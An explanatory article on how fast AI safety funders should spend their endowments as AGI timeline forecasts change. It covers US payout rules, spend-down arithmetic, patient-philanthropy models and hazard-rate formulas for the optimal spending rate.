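# How fast AI safety funders should spend as AI timelines shift

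## What is a spending rate, and why would AI timelines affect it?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and charitable donors fund much of it. The largest donors hold far more money than they give away in any one year, and they invest the rest. Each year they decide how much to give, based partly on how soon they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Many of them believe that AGI could arrive within years or decades, and that the most useful safety work has to happen before it does.

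An endowment is the invested money from which a charity makes its grants. The spending rate is the share of the current endowment that the charity pays out in a year, so a charity that pays out $500 million from a $10 billion endowment has a spending rate of 5%.

A fund meant to last forever has to keep its spending rate at or below what its investments earn after inflation. With returns of 7% and inflation of 2%, it can spend about 5% a year and keep its purchasing power. The New Hanover Community Endowment in North Carolina, which holds $1.8 billion, follows this approach. Its bylaws cap annual giving at 4% of its average assets over five years, according to WHQR's *The Endowment gives update to New Hanover County commissioners* (2026). Its 2027 budget of $63 million is 3.5% of current assets, probably because a five-year average lags a rising market.

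The alternative is a spend-down, a plan to give away all the capital by some date. Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, did some of each. He gave away about $350 million, most of his fortune, during his lifetime and left the rest to a trust that still makes grants more than a century later, according to a New Indian Express article on the new AI fortunes.

### The 5% rule and the funds outside it

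US law sets a minimum spending rate for private foundations, which are typically charities that one family or company endows. According to the 2025 tax return instructions from the IRS, the US tax agency, a foundation takes the market value of the assets it does not use directly for charity, subtracts any debt it took on to buy them, leaves out 1.5% of the remainder as working cash, and must spend 5% of what is left. A $10 billion fund without debts must therefore spend $492.5 million, before small adjustments for taxes. The foundation has until the end of the following year to do this, and it owes a 30% tax on any shortfall. It owes a further 100% tax if it does not make up the shortfall within 90 days of a notice, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. The accounting firm EY (2026) still gave 5% as the general figure in August 2026.

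The rule gives a foundation considerable freedom over timing. It sets no maximum, and a foundation that pays out more than the minimum can carry the excess forward for five years. If the $10 billion fund paid out $1.5 billion in one year, the excess of about $1 billion would cover roughly the next two years' minimum, so the fund could pay almost nothing in those years without penalty. A foundation can also count money it sets aside for a specific project, if it satisfies the IRS that it will pay the money within 60 months. Low-interest loans to charities can count as well, so a foundation's official payout may differ from its grants.

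Large foundations stay close to the minimum payout. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median payout of 5.1% in 2024 among the 144 private foundations with more than $1 billion. It compares this with an estimated return of 7.2% a year over the past five years for a much larger group of foundations. The two figures come from different samples, and the report's publisher, the Institute for Policy Studies, campaigns for higher payouts, but the figures suggest that the typical large foundation's assets grow even after its giving.

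Several kinds of fund have no such minimum. The most common is the donor-advised fund, an account inside a larger charity. The donor gives the money irrevocably, takes the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants from the account later, with no deadline. Sponsors defend these accounts by citing their high payout rate, which was 25.3% in 2024 according to industry figures reprinted by TaxProf Blog.

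That percentage depends heavily on the denominator. The National Philanthropic Trust, a large sponsor, divides the year's grants by assets at the end of the previous year. The economist James Andreoni and the law professor Ray Madoff divide instead by end-of-year assets plus the year's grants, which includes money that arrived during the year. Their method lowers the 2017 rate from 22.4% to 14.7%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2022). It gives 16.6% when applied to the 2024 totals of $64.9 billion in grants and $326.5 billion in assets. An average also doesn't show how many accounts are idle. In one study of 2,600 accounts at Michigan community foundations, cited by the Congressional Research Service, 35% made no grants in 2020.

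Some of the largest new AI-related funds also fall outside the rule, so their spending rates are almost entirely a matter of choice. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, is legally a public charity despite its name, so it does not have to pay out 5% a year. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the legal scholar Ellen Aprill, also concludes that it still qualifies as a public charity. Most of its roughly $130 billion is a 26% stake in the company, which it cannot hand out as cash. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is setting up its Public Benefit Fund as a limited liability company that it wholly owns, and The New Indian Express notes that such a company has no minimum payout either.

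### Promised money and paid money

Funders differ in whether they report commitments, the money they promise in a given year (often for several years ahead), or disbursements, the money they pay out in that year. Under the OECD's *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance*, which governments use to report foreign aid, donors record most commitments in full at once, however long the payments take.

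Suppose a $10 billion fund signs a grant in 2027 that promises a new AI safety institute $900 million, paid as $300 million a year in 2027, 2028 and 2029. The fund makes no other grants, and for simplicity, its capital stays near $10 billion.

| Year | Commitments | Share of capital | Disbursements | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $900 million | 9% | $300 million | 3% |
| 2028 | $0 | 0% | $300 million | 3% |
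| 2029 | $0 | 0% | $300 million | 3% |

The fund appears to spend very fast in 2027 and then stop if we count commitments, but slowly and steadily throughout if we count disbursements. Strictly, a spending rate counts disbursements, because promised money stays in the endowment and earns a return until the fund pays it out. Commitments better reflect a funder's change of mind, because a funder that decides in 2027 to move faster can sign large grants within months, while the payments may take years to catch up.

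Some public records count grants when they are committed, and others when they are paid. The Gates Foundation's *Committed grants* database lists grants by commitment. The Hilton Foundation reports payments by fiscal year and warns that about 90% of the money it awards in its programmes is part of multi-year commitments, so one grant may appear under several years. The New Hanover endowment committed more than $56 million in 2026, not counting its largest grant, a promise of $116 million to reduce the tax cost of a school bond. Including that grant would roughly triple the year's total, though the money will be paid over ten years.

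### How much a fund can pay if it must end

A spend-down needs a yearly figure, and the simplest plan is to pay the same amount every year until nothing remains. Let the fund start with capital K, earn a steady return r, and pay out an amount P each year in a continuous flow. At every moment returns add to the capital and payments reduce it. After T years the fund holds

K·e^(rT) − (P/r)·(e^(rT) − 1),

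where e is the constant 2.718. The left-hand term is what the fund would have reached with no giving, and the other is what the payments, and the returns they would have earned, have taken out. If the fund must be empty at T, this expression equals zero, and solving for the payment as a share of starting capital gives

rate = P/K = r / (1 − e^(−rT)).

Home loans commonly use the same arithmetic, with equal payments that include less interest over time. At a 7% return, a $10 billion fund can afford the following.

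| Years until empty | Yearly payment, share of starting capital | Yearly payment | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.7% | $2.37 billion | $11.9 billion |
| 10 | 13.9% | $1.39 billion | $13.9 billion |
| 20 | 9.3% | $0.93 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Never | 7.0% | $0.70 billion | No limit |

Cutting the horizon from 20 years to 10 raises the payment by about half, and cutting it from 10 to 5 raises it by a further 70%. The five-year fund hands out $6.7 billion less in total than the twenty-year fund (last column), because its money has less time to earn returns.

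These percentages are shares of starting capital. The spending rate is a share of current capital, so it rises as a level plan draws the fund down. The twenty-year fund's rate starts at 9.3%, then reaches 13.9% with ten years left and 23.7% with five left, the same rates at which ten-year and five-year funds start. A high spending rate late in a spend-down therefore doesn't mean that the funder has changed its plan.

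The investment return matters much more over long horizons than short ones. If it falls from 7% to 3%, the twenty-year payment drops from 9.3% to 6.6% of starting capital, while the five-year payment drops from 23.7% to 21.5%. Payment dates also matter slightly. With a 7% annual return and one payment at the end of each year, the twenty-, ten- and five-year rates become 9.4%, 14.2% and 24.4%. These amounts aren't adjusted for inflation, so later payments will buy less as prices rise. The formula gives what a fund can afford under equal payments, but whether payments should be equal depends on when money does the most good.

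### When nobody knows the end date

An AI safety funder whose horizon is the arrival of AGI can't pick a value of T and keep to it, as a family can if it wants its foundation to close within the founder's lifetime. AI timelines are a person's probabilities for the year in which AGI, or similarly powerful AI, arrives. People often shorten them to a median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not, but the median leaves out much of what a funder needs. Two forecasters may share a median of 2036 while one gives a 20% chance of arrival before 2030 and the other gives 2%. A funder who agrees with the first has far more reason to worry about money left unspent in 2029.

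For example, a hypothetical funder with $10 billion believes that AGI will arrive in exactly 5 years or exactly 20, with equal odds, and that any money left unspent by then will be useless. For the average wait of 12.5 years, the formula gives a level payment of 12.0% of starting capital a year. If AGI arrives in year 5, the fund will still hold about $7 billion that it can no longer use. If AGI arrives in year 20, the fund will have been empty for seven and a half years. Planning for 5 years or for 20 would prevent one of these problems but make the other worse.

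Economists handle uncertainty about when AGI will arrive by weighting each possible date by its probability. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) multiply the chance that AGI arrives in each year by the chance that things go well, given the preparation funders have paid for by then. They add up these products and look for the spending schedule that makes the total largest.

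Under this way of counting, nearer timelines can raise the best spending rate. When probability moves from the 2040s to the late 2020s, more of the total depends on how well prepared the world is in the late 2020s, and only money spent before then can affect that. Research grants also take time to have an effect, because grantees have to hire staff, who then have to produce results. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that the actual rate at the time was no more than 3%. They stress that these results depend on their own guesses about the inputs.

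There are also reasons to wait. Invested money earns a return, and if AGI is close, shares in AI companies may rise very quickly, so a donor who waits a few years could have several times as much to give. But the shares may also fall, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that a coalition of nonprofits has pressed the OpenAI Foundation to diversify its holdings in case an AI bubble bursts.

A dollar may also achieve more if it is spent later. Funders might get what Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm, a period shortly before AGI when they know it is coming, and those with money left could spend it on last-minute research or influence. By then, donors may know better which problems matter, and AI systems may do part of the research. Spreading spending out also helps, because each further dollar in a single year tends to achieve less than the one before. Finally, if little can be done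 should AGI be only two or three years off, a donor might save for scenarios in which it takes longer. In Cook and Corlouer's model, this was only occasionally the best strategy.

So shorter AI timelines alone do not settle whether a donor should give more or less this year. The question is whether a large fund should raise or lower its spending rate when its timelines change, by how much, and whether it should do so in one step or gradually.

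## When does a donor do more good by investing first and giving later?

A donor does more good by waiting if its investments grow faster than the cost of doing good, after allowing for the chance that it loses the money before giving it away. Patient philanthropy means investing now to give more later, because the donor values later benefits as much as present ones. Its supporters think waiting usually does more good, and some have in mind waits of decades or even centuries.

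### The interest-rate argument

In *If More Now, Less Later*, the economist Robin Hanson (2013) argued that a positive interest rate is enough to justify waiting. People save when they expect the savings to help them more in future than spending the money now would, even counting lasting benefits of spending such as better health or new skills. A donor who invests the money and gives such a person the larger sum later should therefore leave them better off in the long run than by giving immediately. Hanson asked donors to wait only until the end of their lives, since waiting longer raises tax problems and makes it harder to control how trustees spend the money.

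However, investing first does more good only if the investment grows faster than the cost of helping people. The economist Philip Trammell compared the two rates in an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *How becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*. Suppose that investors can turn $1.00 into $1.06 in a year. People will be richer next year, so the same improvement in their welfare will cost 4% more. If investors cared equally about both years, they would save more until the return fell to about 4%. The return stays at 6% because they value welfare next year about 2% less than welfare this year.

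At these rates, a donor without this impatience can buy about 2% more welfare by investing for a year before giving, and 6.7 times as much by investing for a century. But part of the return on real investments compensates for risk, so the gap between that return and the rate at which the cost of welfare rises overstates people's impatience.

*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, an online post, applies similar reasoning to historical data. It compares a 5.2% yearly return on global shares over 125 years, after inflation, with 2.62% yearly growth in the 10th percentile of world income over 35 years. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, investing before giving to the poor raises the value of a donation by about 2.6% a year. In the comments, the author notes that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, sometimes assumes that the value of extra income falls faster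 as income rises. With GiveWell's figure, the advantage for a small donation shrinks to about 1% a year.

Trammell also considered what happens if global poverty disappears. He assumed returns of 4.4% a year and income growth of 2%. After 279 years, the invested money would have grown 165,000-fold, and typical investors in rich countries would be 250 times richer than today. Giving the fund to those investors would then create slightly more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people now. Trammell offered this as a limit on how far the decline of poverty can weaken the case for waiting, not as a plan. The calculation assumes that extra money keeps improving people's lives at incomes far above any that economists have studied.

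### The best spending rate for a single donor

A donor who accepts this argument still has to decide how much to give each year. The mathematician Frank Ramsey posed a similar question for a nation's savings in 1928, and the answer for a donor depends on three numbers:

- r is the yearly return on the donor's investments after inflation.
- δ is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the donor counts later results for less. For a patient donor, δ reflects only the chance that something, such as a catastrophe or theft, makes the money useless.
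- η measures how quickly returns diminish when the donor spends more in the same year. If η is 1, doubling a year's spending halves the value of the next dollar. If η is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter.

Let x be the amount the donor spends at time t. The next dollar spent at that time has a value of x^(−η), and the donor multiplies this by e^(−δt) because it lies in the future. A dollar invested today will have grown to e^(rt) dollars by then. If the donor holds today's dollar until time t, its value is therefore

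e^((r − δ)t) · x^(−η).

In the best plan, this value is the same at every date. If the value differed between dates, the donor could do more good by moving money to a date where it achieves more. For the value to stay constant, x must grow at a yearly rate of (r − δ)/η.

Now suppose the donor gives away a constant share s of its capital each year. Its capital then grows at r − s, and its giving grows at the same rate. Setting r − s equal to (r − δ)/η and solving for s gives the best spending rate:

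s = (δ + (η − 1)r) / η.

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, proves that no other schedule does as well, although he writes γ where this formula has η. With a 5% return, the formula gives these rates:

| Speed of diminishing returns (η) | δ = 0.5% | δ = 2% | δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No best rate | No best rate | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
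| 1.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 2.75% | 3.5% | 5.0% |

A patient donor with δ = 0.5% should spend 0.5% a year if η is 1, and 2% a year if η is 1.5. A higher η means the returns to giving diminish faster, so the donor spreads its giving more evenly over time by bringing some of its later giving forward. If δ equals the investment return, the donor should spend that return and leave the capital alone, whatever η is.

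A $10 billion fund that spends 0.5% of its assets each year gives $50 million in the first year and increases its giving by 4.5% a year. At 2%, it gives $200 million in the first year and increases its giving by 3% a year. The 0.5% plan gives less each year for about the first 92 years. Both rates are well below the 5% that US law requires of private foundations.

A higher investment return, r, makes the donor richer in future, which is a reason to give more now, but it also increases the reward for waiting. If η is above 1, the first effect is stronger and the best spending rate rises with r. If η is below 1, the second effect is stronger and the rate falls. If η is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and the best spending rate equals δ whatever the return.

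### When the formula recommends waiting forever

For some donors, the formula doesn't give a usable spending rate. With a 5% return and δ = 0.5%, the best spending rate is zero when η is 0.9 and negative below that. At η = 0.5 it is −4%. Under these conditions, a donor can improve any spending plan by slowing it down, because the extra returns always outweigh the discount and the mild penalty for making larger gifts later. But a donor who keeps waiting never gives anything, which is the worst possible result, so the model has no best plan.

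This failure suggests that at least one of the assumptions can't hold forever. A fund that grows at 5% in an economy that grows at 2% would eventually own everything, but its returns would have to fall well before then. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that he would expect patient investors to acquire a growing share of the world's assets until they could no longer profit from other people's impatience.

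A fixed end date also solves the problem. If the donor in this example must spend everything within 20 years, its best plan with η = 0.5 is to increase its giving by 9% a year, reaching about six times the starting amount by the end.

A small donor to a large cause is close to the very low η case, because its gifts barely change what the next dollar achieves. Trammell concluded that such a donor should almost never give a fixed percentage of its income each year. It should give as much as it can now if the cause's funders as a whole are spending too slowly, and save if they are spending too fast.

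### When other funders are less patient

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* points out that the formula assumes a cause has only one funder, or that all its funders coordinate. Most causes have several funders, who differ in patience. Trammell cites a survey of donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find the best ways to help others. Of the 377 people who answered a question about time, 44% didn't discount benefits merely for coming later, while 10% discounted them by 5% a year or more.

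Trammell models two funders who support the same cause, care about its total funding at each date, and differ only in their discount rates. The impatient funder wants more early spending than the patient one does, so the patient funder considers the early years overfunded already and does better to invest. The impatient funder sees that the patient one will pay for the later years, so it concentrates its own money in the early ones. As a result, the impatient funder pays for everything until its money runs out, and then the patient funder pays for everything.

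Even a small difference in patience produces this pattern. With equal starting capital and η = 1, if the patient funder would spend 0.5% a year on its own and the impatient one 0.6%, the patient funder gives nothing for about 117 years. Two funders with identical discount rates could divide the early spending any way they liked.

The wait is shorter if the patient funder holds more of the money. The table below uses Trammell's equations with a 5% return, η = 1, and discount rates of 0.5% and 3%. The middle column covers an impatient funder who counts on the patient one to pay later. The right-hand column covers one who ignores the other's plans and spends 3% of its capital a year.

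| Patient funder's share of all the money | Years before it gives, if the other funder counts on it | Years before it gives, if the other funder ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 107 | 127 |
| 50% | 43 | 54 |
| 90% | 8 | 0 |

Waiting a long time to give therefore suits small, patient funders in causes where less patient donors provide most of the money. A patient funder that holds most of the money for its cause should start giving soon or immediately, because the cause would otherwise have too little funding in the early years.

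### The advantage of spending first

The impatient funder gains from being able to spend first. Suppose each funder starts with $5 billion. If both had to commit to spending schedules at the same time, the impatient funder's money would last 65 years. In reality, the patient funder can see how much the other has spent, and it will step in once that money is gone because it cares about the years that follow. The impatient funder can rely on this, so it spends faster and runs out after 43 years.

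The impatient funder is giving $488 million a year when it stops. By then the patient funder has grown its capital to $42 billion and starts by giving 0.5% of that a year, or $212 million, so the cause's income immediately falls by more than half.

Both funders could do better by agreeing on a different spending schedule. Trammell shows that such an agreement can hold without a contract if each funder can watch the other's spending and return to its original schedule if the other breaks the agreement. The patient funder could also pay the impatient one to slow down. In Trammell (2020), *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, the patient funder often does best by investing everything until it can afford subsidies large enough to bring total spending to the level it prefers. For example, it might promise now to match another funder's grants in 20 years.

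### What this implies for minimum payouts

A minimum payout rule forces a patient funder to give in years when it would rather wait. In the example above, a patient funder with 10% of the money would wait 107 years while its capital grew about 200-fold. A payout rule would make it spend part of that money from the start, when the other funder is already giving more than the patient one thinks best.

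Trammell measures the harm from a minimum spending rule as the fraction of its budget the patient funder would give up to escape the rule. That fraction approaches 100% as the funder's share of the cause's money shrinks towards zero, even if the minimum is no higher than the rate the funder would choose if it were alone. An upper limit on spending never harms the impatient funder nearly as much.

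The result bears on US proposals to extend payout rules to donor-advised funds, such as the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, introduced in 2021. Trammell argues that a fund that pays out nothing may be following a sensible long-term plan, though critics often treat it as a tax dodge. He also suggests a reason for the existing 5% minimum for foundations. If investments return 7% after inflation and the economy grows by 2%, a 5% payout stops foundations from growing faster than the economy.

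His estimate of the harm assumes the patient funder's values are right. A legislator who thinks charities should serve people alive today would see the early spending as the purpose of the rule. The model also leaves out much of what makes long waits risky. Its two funders earn a guaranteed return forever, agree on how valuable the cause is, and can fund only one thing.

Trammell shows that patient funders usually give after impatient ones, even when the grants, such as those for schools or research, produce benefits long after the money is spent. This is because the alternative to a grant today is a larger grant later. If a donor can build one school now or two in 20 years, a more patient donor is more likely to choose the two. The same reasoning applies to grants that reduce the risk of human extinction. But if a dollar spent this year cuts the risk by more than the larger invested sum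 could cut it later, both patient and impatient funders prefer to spend this year.

An earlier version, Trammell (2021), also titled *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, put more weight on waiting. Its abstract stressed that patient funders invest all their money for long periods, and it applied this to the timing of philanthropy. One section used realistic numbers and considered the extreme possibility that patient donors should invest for centuries, until they held a substantial share of the world's wealth. The August 2024 version drops that section, gives more prominence to the advantage of spending first and to payout rules, and adds the proof about delayed benefits.

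### Losing the money or the donor's values

A fund that waits for decades could lose its capital to war, fraud or confiscation. Its trustees could also drift from the founder's aims, or stay loyal to aims that later generations recognise as wrong. Supporters of waiting include the risks of losing capital and of trustees drifting in δ. A fund that earns 5.2% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of losing everything should expect to grow by about 4.2% a year.

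Trammell argued in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues that not knowing the size of these risks makes waiting more attractive. A fund with a steady 1% yearly risk of collapse has about a 13% chance of surviving for 200 years. If the yearly risk is instead equally likely to be zero or 2%, the average is the same, but the chance of surviving rises to 51%, because the fund is certain to survive if the risk is zero. Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, objected that a fund that survives with high returns will already be very rich, so each further dollar will achieve less. Trammell accepted this but thought that most of the value of waiting would still come from the favourable cases.

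The risk of confiscation may also grow with the fund. The interviewers suggested that a very large endowment would attract people who wanted to take it over. Trammell replied that a large fund could also spend more on legal protection, and he did not know which effect would be stronger. If the risk does grow with the fund, δ in the formula would rise over time, and so would the best spending rate.

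### Whether the present is unusually influential

A donor should give now if the present offers unusually good chances to shape the future. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that humanity was living at the "hinge of history", because its choices over the next few centuries would decide whether it survived.

The philosopher William MacAskill questioned this in a 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* As Wiblin and colleagues summarise his argument, humanity could survive for another million centuries, so without further evidence the chance that this century is the most influential is about one in a million. People are also prone to see their own time as special. Evidence might raise the estimate to one in a thousand or one in a hundred, but probably not much further.

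Toby Ord and Carl Shulman were among the critics who replied that early centuries deserve a much higher starting estimate, because an early century can affect all the later ones, and the later ones will have no influence if humanity dies out. Robert Wiblin, the main interviewer, concluded that a starting estimate of 1% was reasonable and that current evidence might raise it to 10%.

Trammell thought that this debate was less decisive than it seemed. Because a fund may not survive for very long, a donor has to compare this century only with the next ten or so centuries, and this makes giving now easier to justify. But if the next 400 years were all equally important, the donor could still invest for most of them and have far more to spend near the end. To justify spending heavily now, the donor needs to believe that this year or decade is unusually important, not just this century.

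He added that interest rates should partly compensate donors for waiting through dangerous periods. If everyone knows there is a 1% chance of extinction each year, investors will demand about one percentage point more interest on loans. This works only if investors agree about the danger. A donor who thinks AGI is much closer than investors expect gets no such compensation.

A donor may also need to fund some work well before the crucial moment, even if that moment is decades away, because later steps depend on earlier ones and money saved until then may not make up for missing preparation. This argument is strongest for causes that need trained specialists.

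### Whether good opportunities will run out

The best grants may disappear as the world gets richer and other donors find them. Hanson accepted this as a good reason to give now. A commenter on *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* gave the example of excellent health charities that receive all the money they can use within five years. A donor who waited would have to support the next best charity.

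The author replied that GiveWell's list of recommendations had been growing. GiveWell recommended three charities in 2015, which it estimated to be 5 to 10 times as effective as giving people cash, and seven in 2018, which it estimated to be 5 to 15 times as effective. But three years is a short period, and the increase may partly reflect GiveWell's own research. Another reader expected the advantage of health charities over cash to shrink as global health improves.

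Donors who wait also learn more about which opportunities are best. Trammell and Lempel pointed out that many donors in effective altruism had changed their main cause within the previous ten years, and Trammell considered learning one of the strongest arguments for waiting. But some of this learning requires making grants and watching the results. Hanson answered that donors could begin this process late in life, when experience would help them learn faster. That might suit an individual donor, but a large fund needs years to hire staff and test its methods.

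### Giving that earns its own return

The benefits of a gift can grow over time. For example, a child who recovers from an illness may stay in school, earn more as an adult, and support a family. According to Hanson, Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell argued that such benefits grow faster than the economy.

Hanson replied that people who save or turn down loans have already rejected this kind of spending in favour of financial returns. This assumes that the recipients can choose freely, and he conceded that it fails for people who save nothing and borrow as much as they can. Many of the world's poorest people may be in that position because nobody will lend to them at a reasonable rate. Trammell also accepted that poor regions can grow faster than the interest rate while they catch up with rich ones. He replied that this can't last forever, so it is only a reason to give now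 rather than a few years from now. But those years of rapid growth may be all that matters to a donor who plans to wait a few decades at most.

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects that the donor doesn't need to do the investing, because if poor people receive $10 billion now and invest it at 7% a year, they will have $8.68 trillion in 2126. Trammell's argument implies that the recipients wouldn't invest all of it for that long, because they care more about themselves than about their distant descendants. Waiting therefore does more good only because the donor overrides that preference, and some donors will think they have no right to do that.

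Recruiting other donors can also be a form of investment, according to Trammell, but only if the new donors keep investing and recruiting too. If they spend everything the following year, the money has simply moved. He also warned that recruiting redirects money that people might have given to good causes anyway. Wiblin worried that a movement that only saved money and recruited would look like a pyramid scheme. Trammell gave this some weight, but thought that a group could explain its reasons openly and fund the best current opportunities while it saved.

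### What patient donors have recommended and tried

In 2020, Trammell suggested that patient donors as a group might spend about 1% of their assets a year. He assumed that η was 1, the present was a typical time, and the yearly chance of losing the money or its purpose was 1%. The same formula gives 3% if a donor puts that chance at 3%, or at 2% with η at 1.5. Cook and Corlouer later estimated at least 5% a year for AI risk, partly because they expected AGI to end the useful period for spending within decades.

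These percentages apply to everything a donor can expect to give, including future income. A fund with $10 billion that also expects new gifts with a present value of $10 billion should count both, so a 1% rate means giving $200 million, which is 2% of its current capital.

Trammell estimated that donors in effective altruism were spending roughly 5% of their assets a year, which he thought was a little too high. He told Wiblin and colleagues there was perhaps a one in three chance that within five years he would instead conclude that donors should have been saving less.

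His standard was so strict that he advised patient donors not to increase their spending in response to the COVID-19 pandemic, despite the enormous damage, because most of the harm would fall within a few years and governments were already willing to pay to reduce it. He thought they should instead save for crises with unusually lasting effects, or wait until they were rich enough to fund much better preparation for the next pandemic.

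Few donors have tried to invest for this long. In the interview, Trammell and Lempel agreed that donors had no easy way to commit money to long-term investment. Even a donor-advised fund doesn't stop the donor or a successor from spending the money early.

Founders Pledge, a charity that encourages entrepreneurs to give away part of their wealth, has since set up a Patient Philanthropy Fund to fill this gap. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which uses data from 2025, presents the fund as an option for donors who want to invest beyond their own lifetimes, but warns that such funds carry risks, as do private trusts and foundations.

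The best-known historical attempt to invest first and give later had modest results. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in his will, to be invested for 200 years. In *Parable of the Multiplier Hole*, Hanson reports that the two funds held $5 million and $2.3 million in 1990. Judged by these final balances, they earned 2.2% and 1.8% a year after inflation. If the cost of improving people's welfare rises by 2% a year, as Trammell assumed in his 279-year example, money invested at those returns gains almost nothing by waiting.

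## How does a chance that AGI arrives soon change the best spending rate?

Trammell's discount rate δ for patient donors, about 1% a year, covered only the chance of losing the money or its purpose. A funder who expects AGI within a decade or two, and thinks it would make their money useless, has to use a much higher rate.

The simplest model assumes that money can no longer help once AGI arrives. ScienceMon (2025), in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, gives a donor's reasons for this assumption. If superintelligence arrives soon and goes badly, the donor won't be alive in 2040 to help anyone, and if it goes well, nobody will need the help much. Some philanthropists dispute the assumption.

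### One divided by the expected years left

The derivation below adapts a standard model of retirement that the economist Menahem Yaari published in 1965. A funder spending an endowment without knowing when AGI will arrive is in a similar position to a retiree spending savings without knowing when they will die.

Let S(t) be the probability that AGI has not arrived by time t, and let returns be logarithmic (η = 1). If the funder spends x(t) at time t, an extra dollar at that time is worth 1/x(t).

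1. In the formula for a single donor, a dollar held until time t has a value of e^((r − δ)t) / x(t) when η is 1. Now it helps only if AGI has not arrived, so its value is S(t)·e^((r − δ)t) / x(t).
2. As before, the best plan keeps this value the same at every date. So x(t) = c·S(t)·e^((r − δ)t), where c is a constant.
3. To pay x(t) at time t, the funder must set aside x(t)·e^(−rt) today, which equals c·S(t)·e^(−δt). The return r has cancelled out.
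4. The sums set aside for all dates must add up to the capital K. If D is the total of S(t)·e^(−δt) over all future dates, then c·D = K.
5. AGI has not arrived today, so S(0) = 1 and the funder's spending now is c. The best spending rate is c/K = 1/D.

D is the expected number of years left, with later years discounted. Suppose AGI will arrive in exactly 5 years or exactly 15, with equal odds, and δ is zero. The first five years count in full and the next ten count half, so D is 10 years, the average of 5 and 15. The best rate is then 10%.

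If the hazard rate (the chance that AGI arrives in the coming year if it hasn't yet) stays constant at h, then D = 1/(δ + h) and the best spending rate is δ + h. A funder with a δ of 0.5% and a constant hazard rate of 4% should spend 4.5% a year. *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality* (Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury, 2012) gives the equivalent result for retirees with logarithmic preferences, who should spend their wealth divided by their expected discounted remaining lifetime.

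For other values of η, a constant hazard rate simply joins δ in the formula for a single donor, which becomes s = (δ + h + (η − 1)r) / η. With a 5% return and a δ of 0.5%, it gives these rates:

| Speed of diminishing returns (η) | No chance of AGI | 4% chance a year | 20% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No best rate | 4.0% | 36.0% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 20.5% |
| 1.5 | 2.0% | 4.7% | 15.3% |
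| 2 | 2.75% | 4.75% | 12.75% |

With even a 4% yearly chance of AGI, waiting forever is no longer the best plan for a funder. At 4%, how quickly the funder's returns diminish (η) hardly affects the best spending rate, because the discount rate plus the yearly chance of AGI (δ + h) is close to the investment return. At 20%, a funder whose returns diminish quickly should spend at about a third of the rate of one whose returns diminish slowly.

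### How this differs from level payments

With logarithmic returns to spending and no discounting, the funder increases its payments in line with its investment returns, but scales them down by the chance that AGI has already arrived. If the end date is certain to be ten years away and investments return 7%, the funder starts by spending 10% of its capital a year, and its payments double over the decade. A plan with equal annual payments would start at 13.9%.

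The two plans differ more when the date is uncertain. For example, the $10 billion fund might expect AGI in exactly 5 or exactly 20 years, with equal odds. The level plan, based on the average wait of 12.5 years, pays out $1.2 billion a year. Under the logarithmic rule, the fund starts by giving 8%, or $800 million, a year and raises this to about $1.14 billion by year 5. If AGI doesn't arrive then, it cuts its giving to about $570 million a year and raises it again until year 20. The fund never runs out early, but if AGI arrives in year 5, about $8.5 billion is still unspent, compared with $7 billion under the level plan.

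### Five years or twenty-five

Most funders are unsure which of several forecasts to believe. Suppose a funder considers two hypothetical scenarios, with average waits for AGI of 5 and 25 years, and discounts only for the chance that AGI arrives. The best spending rate is then one divided by the probability-weighted average of the two waits.

| Credence in the short scenario | Expected years left | Best spending rate | First-year giving from $10 billion |
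|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 4.0% | $400 million |
| 10% | 23 | 4.3% | $435 million |
| 30% | 19 | 5.3% | $526 million |
| 50% | 15 | 6.7% | $667 million |
| 70% | 11 | 9.1% | $909 million |
| 90% | 7 | 14.3% | $1.43 billion |
| 100% | 5 | 20.0% | $2 billion |

When a funder's credence in short timelines rises from 10% to 50%, its best spending rate rises by only about half. The rate doesn't reach 10% until credence reaches 75%. Going from 90% to 100% credence raises the rate from 14.3% to 20%, which is more than a third of the total rise.

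This is because the funder averages years, and the long scenario contains five times as many. At 50% credence, the long scenario accounts for 12.5 of the 15 expected years. Each shift of ten percentage points towards the short scenario removes two expected years, which matters little when the funder expects 23 years but a lot when it expects 7.

Spending too fast is also the worse of the two possible mistakes. If the funder spends slowly and AGI arrives early, it wastes the remaining money, but the work will have been reasonably funded in every year that mattered. If it spends at 20% and AGI takes 25 years, it will have very little to give for most of that time, and with logarithmic returns the first dollars in a year are the most valuable.

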